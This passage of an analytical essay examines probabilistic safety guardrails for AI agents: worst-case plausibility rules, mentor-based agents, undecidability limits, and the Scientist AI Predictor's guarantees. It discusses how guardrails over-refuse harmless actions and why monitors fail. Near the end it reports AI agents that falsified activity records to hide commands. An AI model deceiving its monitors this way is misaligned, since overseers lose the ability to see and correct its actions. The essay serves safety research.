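The theorem makes the problem worse because it requires a very small $\alpha$. Under the prior Bengio suggests, a true hypothesis of $K$ bits has a prior weight of about $2^{-K}$, so $\alpha$ has to be below $\delta\,2^{-K}$. An alarmist copy can be the true program plus a clause of $c$ bits that makes one action catastrophic. Until someone tries that action, the copy has $2^{-c}$ times the weight of the true hypothesis.

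Suppose the data have ruled out nearly everything else, so the truth holds almost all the posterior weight. The copy's weight is then about $2^{-c}$, and the copy is plausible if this is at least $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ just below its limit, every copy stays in the set that satisfies

$$c \;\le\; K + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

(The copies also take some weight from the truth. If no clause is the beginning of another, all the copies together weigh at most as much as the truth, which changes the limit by at most one bit.)

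The table uses $\delta = 0.01$ and assumes that ten bits of each clause describe the catastrophe and the rest identify the action.

| Length of the true hypothesis | Limit on $\alpha$ | Longest clause | Actions a clause can pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $10^{-8}$ | 26 bits | 65,000 |
| 100 bits | $8\times10^{-33}$ | 106 bits | $8\times10^{28}$ |
| 1,000 bits | $10^{-303}$ | 1,006 bits | $7\times10^{299}$ |

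In a more complex world, the plausible set therefore includes more alarmist hypotheses, and more elaborate ones. Specifying a 400-character email takes about 800 bits, at two bits per character. If the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, then for every 400-character email, the plausible set includes a hypothesis under which sending exactly that email is a disaster.

The rule can also block familiar actions. A hypothesis can include a clause that makes the valve safe until the $n$-th opening and deadly after that, and specifying $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. With $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ and ten bits for the catastrophe, such a hypothesis stays plausible up to about the 98,000th opening. Even if people had opened the valve 50,000 times without incident, the guardrail would not let the agent open it. With a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, it would take around $10^{300}$ safe openings before the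 guardrail allowed the agent to open the valve.

### What a looser plausibility level gives up

The obvious remedy is a larger $\alpha$, which the agent in the bandit simulation also needed to earn much reward. At $\alpha = 0.001$, only clauses of up to about ten bits remain, so most of the far-fetched alarms disappear.

But some alarms are true. Suppose the bypass valve really is dangerous, and adding this danger to the simplest account of the plant takes a 15-bit clause. The hypothesis with the clause is then true, but it has about 1/33,000 of the simpler hypothesis's weight, and no observation will change that ratio until the boiler bursts. At $\alpha = 0.001$ it is not in the plausible set, so the guardrail allows the agent to open the valve.

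Before anyone opens the valve, the data are the same in both cases, so no value of $\alpha$ can keep the true warnings and discard false alarms of the same length. In effect, $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ is the length of the most elaborate untested danger that the guardrail takes into account, and the developer has to choose it without help from the data.

Data already collected can relax the rule if one restarts the theorem from the current posterior, but this requires an assumption about how much weight the truth now has. If it has half the weight, $\alpha$ only has to be below 0.005 for $\delta = 0.01$, and the rule can ignore clauses longer than about eight bits. However, the truth has half the weight only if the plant has no untested danger that takes more than a bit or so to describe. A developer who assumed this would be assuming most of what the guardrail is supposed to check.

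### An agent that hands decisions to a mentor

Another remedy is to let somebody else try the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest a *mentor* who demonstrates harmless behaviour, and they cite Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, described earlier, which avoids unprecedented events. Cohen and Hutter give proofs for their own agent, but Bengio and colleagues do not prove a bound on over-caution for a guardrail with a mentor.

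That agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and tries to collect as much as possible, with later rewards counting for less. It keeps two posteriors, one over models of the world and one over models of how the mentor acts. At each step it does the following:

1. As described earlier, it finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the world-models that make up a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior. This reward is the pessimistic value, $Y$.
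2. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from the posteriors and calculates the expected reward $X$ from letting that mentor act in that world.
3. It draws a positive random number $Z$ and hands the decision to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$ or if $Y = 0$. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

If $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2, $X$ is 0.8 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent asks the mentor with probability 0.15. The condition $Y = 0$ covers the case where, for every policy, some model under consideration predicts zero reward forever. A guardrail would reject every action in that case, but this agent lets the mentor act. If the mentor opens the bypass valve and nothing happens, the alarmist model loses all its weight.

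Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same situation, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor tends to 0. Both results hold with probability 1, provided that the true world is among the world-models and the mentor's policy is among the mentor-models. The actual rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent can predict a reward of zero but never observes one.

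The agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

The proofs don't indicate how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter say that the total reward lost while learning can't be bounded in general environments because of traps, which are mistakes that can't be undone. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

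Part of the protection comes from the mentor choosing the action rather than approving one the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to see the danger in a complicated plan they would never have come up with themselves. A guardrail that sent its rejected actions to a person for approval would lose some of this protection, because the person would be judging exactly the proposals it had flagged as suspicious.

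### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The plausible set comes from the imitation system of Cohen and colleagues, which is more restrictive but has a bound on how often it asks for help. Its hypotheses describe what a human demonstrator would do, so it does not need to predict how the world will respond. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and the remaining probability goes to asking the demonstrator for help.

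For example, suppose one plausible model of an engineer assigns probability 0.7 to opening a valve and 0.3 to waiting, while another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator opens the valve with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. The answer is evidence about what the models disagree on. Asking therefore produces data that reduce the imitator's caution, whereas a guardrail produces no such data when it rejects an action.

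Write $\theta_t$ for the probability of asking at step $t$, $|A|$ for the number of possible actions and $w$ for the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. If the true model is in the collection, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big] \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The right-hand side is finite, so the imitator cannot keep querying at a constant rate forever. But dividing $\alpha$ by ten multiplies the bound by a thousand. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether this dependence on $\alpha$ can be improved.

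Their toy example shows how far the bound can be from actual behavior. The imitator stands in for a travel agent who chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three clients, and a client quits if the choices clearly do not match their tastes. With 17 actions, 531,441 models of equal prior weight and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about 12,300 steps per run call for a recommendation, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of them.

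They also prove that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. The result applies while the true model stays in the plausible set, and it assumes that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to which of the two is acting. The bound is again very weak. With the toy example's settings, even over a single step, it is below 1 only for events with a probability of less than about $10^{-2.6\times10^{16}}$ under the demonstrator.

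### Actions that no human has tried

Neither system solves the problem for actions that no human would take. The imitator either asks the demonstrator or copies them, so it never takes an action to which the true demonstrator model gives zero probability, as long as that model is in the plausible set. The pessimistic agent has more freedom, but Cohen and Hutter prove that as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that it ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to 0. The safety result and the over-caution both arise because an alarmist model keeps the agent from opening the valve, and only the mentor can get rid of that model.

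A mentor makes routine work possible and lets the agent choose more consistently among things people already do, which may be very valuable. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain to be real, and that an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ could exploit them. But if the agent's purpose is to find a treatment or design that nobody has thought of, the mentor provides no evidence about the most valuable actions.

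Engineers could first test a new action on a small scale. Suppose they open the same kind of valve on a test boiler and nothing happens. This refutes every hypothesis under which such valves burst boilers of any size, but not a hypothesis that exempts test boilers. If the original clause took 20 bits and the exemption takes another 12, the surviving hypothesis is 32 bits long. If the true hypothesis is 20 bits long, the limit is 26, so the rule now allows the action. If the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, the limit is 1,006, and the rule still blocks the action. Records from a thousand other plants that have opened the valve have the same weakness, since a clause can single out the remaining plant with about ten more bits.

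An experiment is an action, so either the guardrail has to allow it or people have to run it on their own judgement. Leaving experiments to the agent's curiosity would be worse. An agent guaranteed to match the best possible policy in the long run has to keep exploring, and Cohen and Hutter say this guarantee rules out safe behaviour in general environments.

### Limits that come from computation

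Alarmist hypotheses persist when there is too little data to rule them out, no matter how much computing power the guardrail has. Even if the guardrail were given the true hypothesis, it could block harmless actions, because it may be impossible to compute which actions are harmful.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a language model that can produce any finite string and a policy that forbids some strings. They prove that a program can block every forbidden string and pass every permitted one only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether a string is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, any program that blocks every forbidden string also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. This is because a program that wrongly blocked only finitely many could be corrected with a list of exceptions,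 and the corrected program would decide the policy.

Policies about what a program does when it runs are typically undecidable. For example, a program might run a long calculation and open the bypass valve if the calculation ever finishes. Deciding whether it opens the valve means deciding whether the calculation finishes, which no algorithm can do for every calculation. A guardrail could simulate the program for a million steps, but if the calculation is still going, the guardrail has to block the program to be safe. It will therefore also block harmless programs that take a long time.

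The result applies only partly to a probabilistic guardrail. It concerns checks that a computer can run, so it does not cover an exact Bayesian oracle over all programs. But suppose a computer could run the worst-case rule and the agent's actions included programs of any length. In at least $1-\delta$ of runs, the rule blocks every action whose true harm probability is above $C$. If the set of actions above $C$ is undecidable, the rule would also have to block infinitely many actions below $C$ in those runs. Accepting a failure probability therefore does not avoid the problem. Neither does making random decisions, since Amer and colleagues show that any randomised check for an undecidable policy is wrong with probability at least one half on some string.

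Even if the rule blocks infinitely many actions, they may be a tiny share of what an agent proposes. Amer and colleagues point out that for any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a check that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. It allows only a finite list of permitted outputs, which covers nearly all of the probability of permitted outputs, but no general algorithm can produce such lists. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect check also exists, although nobody may know how to build it. Alarmist hypotheses are a more serious practical problem because they can make the rule block even the most ordinary actions.

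The result also gives a reason to check individual actions. If developers can list the harmful actions, and a monitor can detect and stop each one before it happens, the monitor can enforce the policy perfectly without predicting what the whole program will do. This works for opening the bypass valve, but not for sending a file, where the harm depends on what the recipient's computer does with it.

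### When refusing is harmful

The worst-case rule can only reject actions, so it protects people only if doing nothing is safe. This is true in the exploding bandit, where nothing can explode once the guardrail has rejected every arm, but a real boiler keeps heating up while the agent does nothing.

Refusals also have less dramatic drawbacks. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects that refusing leaves the user stuck, and that it is all-or-nothing when the guardrail should be deciding how far an action may reach. An agent may need access to one folder but not the whole account. A guardrail can accommodate this by letting the agent propose a narrower action after a rejection, but if the posterior is approximate, each further proposal gives the agent another chance to find an error in it.

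Users may also switch off a guardrail that gets in their way. *Parallax* (2026) says that this happened with overly aggressive antivirus software, but gives no measurements. A strict guardrail could therefore be less safe overall than a looser one. Suppose it lowers the yearly chance of an accident at a plant from 5% to 0.1%, but one plant in ten disables it. The average chance is then about 0.6%, twice what it would be with a looser guardrail that allowed 0.3% and that every plant kept.

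One way to reduce the danger of doing nothing is to allow a few emergency actions in advance. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a check for robots controlled by a language model, rejects ordinary actions whenever anything is wrong with their authorisation. Its design allows a separate list of emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or calling a human. For the boiler, the list might include shutting off the burner. This works when engineers know in advance which actions are safe. But shutting off the burner on a freezing night can burst the pipes, and the bound on harm does not cover actions that bypass the guardrail.

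A more general response is to give refusal a cost and choose the cheapest option. *CATWAY* (2026), which is about robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, traces this rule back to classical decision theory. The worst-case rule could do something similar by treating waiting as one more action with its own harm probability. Suppose the agent can open the relief valve or wait, and two hypotheses are plausible:

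| | Harm probability of opening the valve | Harm probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge accurate | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Gauge jammed | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Worst case | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Comparing the worst cases would lead the agent to open the valve, which the ordinary rule forbids at $C = 0.05$. Proposition 4.5 covers both figures at once, so the true harm probability of opening the valve is at most 0.10 whenever the guarantee holds. The developer gives up the fixed threshold, however, so the agent may take actions whose worst-case harm probability exceeds $C$, and nobody can say in advance how much total risk it will run. The 2026 Scientist AI design also measures harm relative to abstention.

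At the $\alpha$ the theorem requires, even this comparison may fail. It fails if the plausible set contains one alarmist hypothesis under which opening the relief valve is certain to kill someone and another under which waiting one more minute is certain to do so. The worst-case probability of harm is then 1 for both actions, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Cohen and Hutter's agent calls its mentor when its pessimistic value is zero, but this helps only if the mentor can answer before the boiler bursts.

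## How does the Scientist AI design of 2026 use such a check?

Scientist AI is Bengio's plan for building something close to a Bayesian oracle. Its guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, as the last example compared opening the relief valve with waiting. But it uses the posterior probability of harm instead of the highest harm probability in the plausible set, and it offers a different kind of guarantee.

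### A predictor that does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed the design as an alternative to AI agents. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and a neural network that uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. The system has no goals of its own and only outputs probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want it to help scientists, help build more capable AI safely, and vet the actions that agents propose.

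Bengio and a partly different group of co-authors published a formal account in June 2026 and revised it in July. The account assumes that its estimates converge for typical queries. It calls the network the *Predictor*. Everything that acts is outside the Predictor, in software called the *scaffold*, which may also call an untrusted agent. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. For example, the Predictor can learn that a forecast would move a market, but training doesn't reward it if the market moves.

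The design also separates claims from facts. Suppose the caretaker of the flats writes that the air is fine. The training data record that he wrote this, while whether the air is fine is a separate, unobserved variable that may help explain why he wrote it. A developer can then ask about the gas in the flats instead of what somebody would write about it. The June paper assumes, without proof, that the Predictor will understand such questions as people mean them, and it claims only a partial solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

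### How the guardrail decides

Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm if the answer goes out, $p_1$, and if the system withholds it, $p_0$. The guardrail compares the two on the log-odds scale:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

It withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a trigger threshold $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, it withholds any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more.

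Suppose an engineer asks whether the boiler can take a higher pressure, and will raise the pressure if the Predictor's answer is favourable. The posterior weights and the risks of raising the pressure are the same as before, and the last column adds invented risks of leaving the pressure unchanged.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Harm probability if released | Harm probability if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
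| Gauge accurate | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Gauge reads low | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gauge jammed | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Posterior average | | 0.0107 | 0.00175 |

The log-odds rise from −6.35 to −4.53, so $\Delta$ is 1.82 and the guardrail withholds the answer. The posterior-average rule with a threshold of 0.05 allowed the same increase in pressure. The new guardrail is stricter here because the boiler is fairly safe if left alone, and releasing the answer makes an explosion about six times as likely.

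The decision still depends on the jammed-gauge hypothesis. If the Predictor has lost it, $\Delta$ falls to 0.69 and the guardrail releases the answer. With these numbers, the hypothesis blocks the answer as long as its weight is above about 0.0014.

Because the limit is on log-odds, it allows larger absolute increases in the probability of harm when the situation is already dangerous. At $\tau = 1$, an answer may raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.53, which adds 23 accidents per hundred cases, but not from 0.0001 to 0.0003, which adds two per ten thousand. A developer who cares about the number of accidents would probably also want to limit the absolute increase.

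The safety margin the June paper recommends is hard to set when probabilities are small, because a small error can change the log-odds a lot. If the Predictor estimates $p_1$ as 0.0087 and $p_0$ as 0.00375, each estimate is off by only 0.002, but $\Delta$ is 0.85 and the guardrail releases the answer.

### What happened to the maximum over hypotheses

The June paper never takes a maximum over hypotheses in its definitions or proofs, and it does not cite the guardrail paper. Its definition and analysis of the new guardrail give no reason for leaving the maximum out.

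In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune an existing model in the short term into a guardrail that would estimate bounds on worst-case scenarios, and to build a Bayesian system in the long term that averages the probability of harm over all plausible theories. The 2026 design follows the second plan. Its designers expect the average to be cautious, because any plausible interpretation under which an answer is dangerous raises the posterior probability of harm. It does, but only in proportion to the interpretation's weight, which may be tiny.

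The average avoids much of the over-caution of the worst-case rule. In the earlier example of the unopened bypass valve, suppose an alarmist hypothesis has a weight of one in a million. If the probability of harm is otherwise 0.001, this hypothesis raises the log-odds of harm by only 0.001, so the guardrail allows an answer that leads someone to open the valve. Under the worst-case rule, the same hypothesis could keep the valve shut indefinitely.

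But if the valve really is dangerous and the true hypothesis has a weight of 1 in 33,000, the log-odds rise by about 0.03, and the guardrail allows this answer too. The worst-case rule would have blocked it at a small enough $\alpha$. As far as I can see, the new guardrail does not separate true warnings from false ones, but ignores more of both than the worst-case rule does.

The guardrail can still be over-cautious in very safe situations. If the probability of harm is otherwise one in 100 million, the one-in-a-million alarm multiplies the odds by about 100, and $\Delta$ is 4.6. The June paper replaces any probability below a small number $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ to keep the log-odds finite. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, both probabilities become 0.00001, $\Delta$ is zero and the guardrail releases the answer. So $\varepsilon$ partly serves the same purpose as $\alpha$, since it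 determines how improbable a danger must be for the guardrail to ignore it.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Proposition 4.5 limits the true harm probability of every action that passes the worst-case rule. The June paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, instead limits the probability that training produces a *dangerous* Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, after passing through its own guardrail, raise the log-odds of harm over a whole deployment by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that withholds everything.

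The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the exact posterior. It then uses two numbers:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random initial settings.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

At every step of training,

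$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof averages over bands. Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average is too. If at most one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The hard part is showing that both factors are small.

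#### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The authors argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 safety-critical replies to each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

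I don't find the illustration reassuring, because its result depends almost entirely on assuming that the errors are independent. The same network makes all 10,000 judgements, so one misconception, such as the belief that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could produce every error. If one Predictor in a thousand in some band had that misconception, and it was enough to cause the harm, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 0.001.

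An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. In the simplest case, a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with very many dimensions, and harm requires an unusually large share of the total squared error to fall in a few of them. If 100 of a million dimensions matter for harm, their expected share is 0.01%, and the probability that it reaches 1% is below $10^{-7{,}800}$.

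Real errors do not point in random directions, and the appendix acknowledges that the argument can fail if harmful errors barely change the training loss. Dropping a rare hypothesis is an error of this kind. The June paper requires training to give harm queries some minimum weight, which should help, but a rare hypothesis could still have little effect on the loss for those queries.

The argument also applies only to harms that require many wrong judgements or very large ones. A single wrong answer may be enough to burst the boiler. The worst-case rule is designed for such cases, but the 2026 theorem gives little assurance in them unless the required error is so large that few Predictors make it.

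#### Does training favour them?

The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training contains no signal that rewards harmful outcomes. Formally, training must satisfy a symmetry called *consequence-invariance*, which means that swapping future outcomes the prior treats as equivalent must not change how training behaves.

In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast influences the direction. The set-up is symmetric around zero, so if a consequence-invariant Predictor pushes the number up at 3, it must push the number down equally strongly at −3. It therefore cannot steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, though it could still steer it towards 0. The design requires this symmetry of the training process, but not of every Predictor along the way, because a random initial network will almost certainly lack it.

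Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if dangerousness correlated with something the optimiser responds to, such as the size of the gradients. The authors suggest testing for this among Predictors with similar loss. They concede that nobody can compute $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

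#### Safe relative to what?

The table sets the two guarantees side by side.

| | Worst-case rule | Guardrail of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares with a threshold | Highest harm probability in the plausible set | Rise in the posterior log-odds of harm compared with withholding |
| What the guarantee limits | True harm probability of each allowed action | Probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor |
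| Standard for judging harm | The true hypothesis | The exact posterior |
| What can go wrong by chance | Unlucky data | An unlucky training run |
| What it needs | An exact posterior and $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$ | Small $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ |

The third row matters most. In the earlier case where gauges jammed more often than the prior assumed, the guardrail and the definition of a dangerous Predictor would both use the posterior's figure, which was far too low. Theorem 5.26 does not need realizability, but without that assumption there is less reason to think the posterior is right about harm.

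Even a correct posterior does not make a whole deployment safe. With $\tau = 0.1$, the guardrail would release 50 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1. If these increases add up, the total is nearly 5, which raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to about 0.13. The authors therefore assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total increase within the limit. They suggest a risk budget as one way to ensure this.

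If that assumption holds, a simpler result in an appendix applies without $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$. It shows that as the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system's risk approaches that of a guardrail with the exact posterior. Theorem 5.26 is meant to cover systems whose Predictor has not yet converged, which includes every system anyone will actually use.

### Confidence on typical queries

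The June paper also has a condition against confident mistakes, called *epistemic caution*. For a small number $\rho$, a query is a failure if the Predictor gives a probability below $\rho/2$ when the posterior is above $\rho$. The same applies to probabilities near 1. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every such $\rho$, the share of failures among the queries it receives in use tends to zero as training continues.

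When $\rho = 0.01$, a Predictor that has lost the hypothesis that the gauge is jammed fails. It estimates the risk of raising the pressure at 0.0027, which is below 0.005, while the posterior probability is 0.0107, which is above $\rho$.

The proof that failures become rare assumes that the share of queries with errors above any fixed size tends to zero. Every failure involves an error of more than $\rho/2$, so the share of queries with failures also tends to zero. Epistemic caution therefore follows almost immediately from an assumption that the training works.

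The condition limits the share of failures but does not prevent any particular one. If one query in a million is a failure and the system answers ten million a day, it makes about ten confident mistakes daily, and these could be on the queries where a mistake does the most damage. Dangerous situations are often unusual, so I expect failures to be more common there than the overall rate suggests. The paper compares such mistakes to the failure of well-established scientific theories when a new experiment tests them in unfamiliar conditions.

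They also assume elsewhere that the estimate for each query converges to the posterior. But this doesn't guarantee that the estimate for any given query will be right by a particular date, and a developer has to release the system at some point.

### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 5.26 is about misalignment that arises inside the Predictor. It does not cover honest mistakes, in which the Predictor misjudges a danger only because it has too little data or computing power. It also does not cover cases where somebody designs the prior or selects the data so that even an accurate posterior leads to harm. The authors leave systems with several interacting Predictors to future work.

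The theorem also does not establish the safety of agents built around the Predictor, an exclusion that matters more for vetting agents. It covers the release of answers, where withholding an answer is supposed to be the safe choice. According to the paper, a guardrail for actions would need a safe default action instead.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how such a guardrail might work when an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The surrounding software compares these estimates with fixed limits and can then allow the installation, ask for more checks or human approval, or switch to something safer. Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one layer of protection, alongside limits on the agent's permissions and independent monitoring.

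### When the agent is more capable than the guardrail

An agent may propose a plan that is harmful for reasons its guardrail cannot work out. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters outside a language model cannot always detect harmful prompts or outputs efficiently. The paper raises this as an objection to Scientist AI.

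To address this problem, the 2025 proposal had already required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Ball and colleagues reply that if a trustworthy system is that capable, and probably costs about the same to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI.

That is a good question for a developer choosing what to build, but the guardrail can still be useful. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents despite the risks, and a guardrail could make those agents safer even if the companies should have built something else. The impossibility result shows that some models defeat filters, but not how often an ordinary agent would. It rules out a general guarantee that an external check will catch everything. When the filter checks outputs, the result applies even to some filters that run for longer than the model they check.

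Equal capability is also hard to maintain. A developer would have to improve the guardrail whenever the agent improved, and measure capability in the areas where the agent might cause harm. The 2025 proposal would let the guardrail use extra computing time on difficult cases, generating explanations to reduce its uncertainty before it decides. This may help if the guardrail can identify those cases.

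The guardrail also needs an accurate account of what the agent is about to do. Lu and Bengio discuss a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face. The agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that relied on such a record would assess the wrong action, however good its posterior was.

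### What exists so far

The published work describes a design, not a finished guardrail. The June paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor and leaves tests of its assumptions about language, data and confidence to future work. Lu and Bengio also describe design requirements and report no results from a working system.

In July 2026 LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA. LawZero said these would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. The announcement includes no results and does not specify which components LawZero has already built.

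The plan for the first version may also have changed. In 2025 the plan was to fine-tune an existing frontier model as the short-term guardrail. The June paper says that the Predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model, because it should learn the meaning of "true" from data that separate facts from claims. The paper acknowledges that experiments with a fine-tuned language model could still provide evidence about the approach. Such an experiment would be much cheaper than training a Predictor from scratch, and researchers could use it to compare the new guardrail with the worst-case rule on the same actions.
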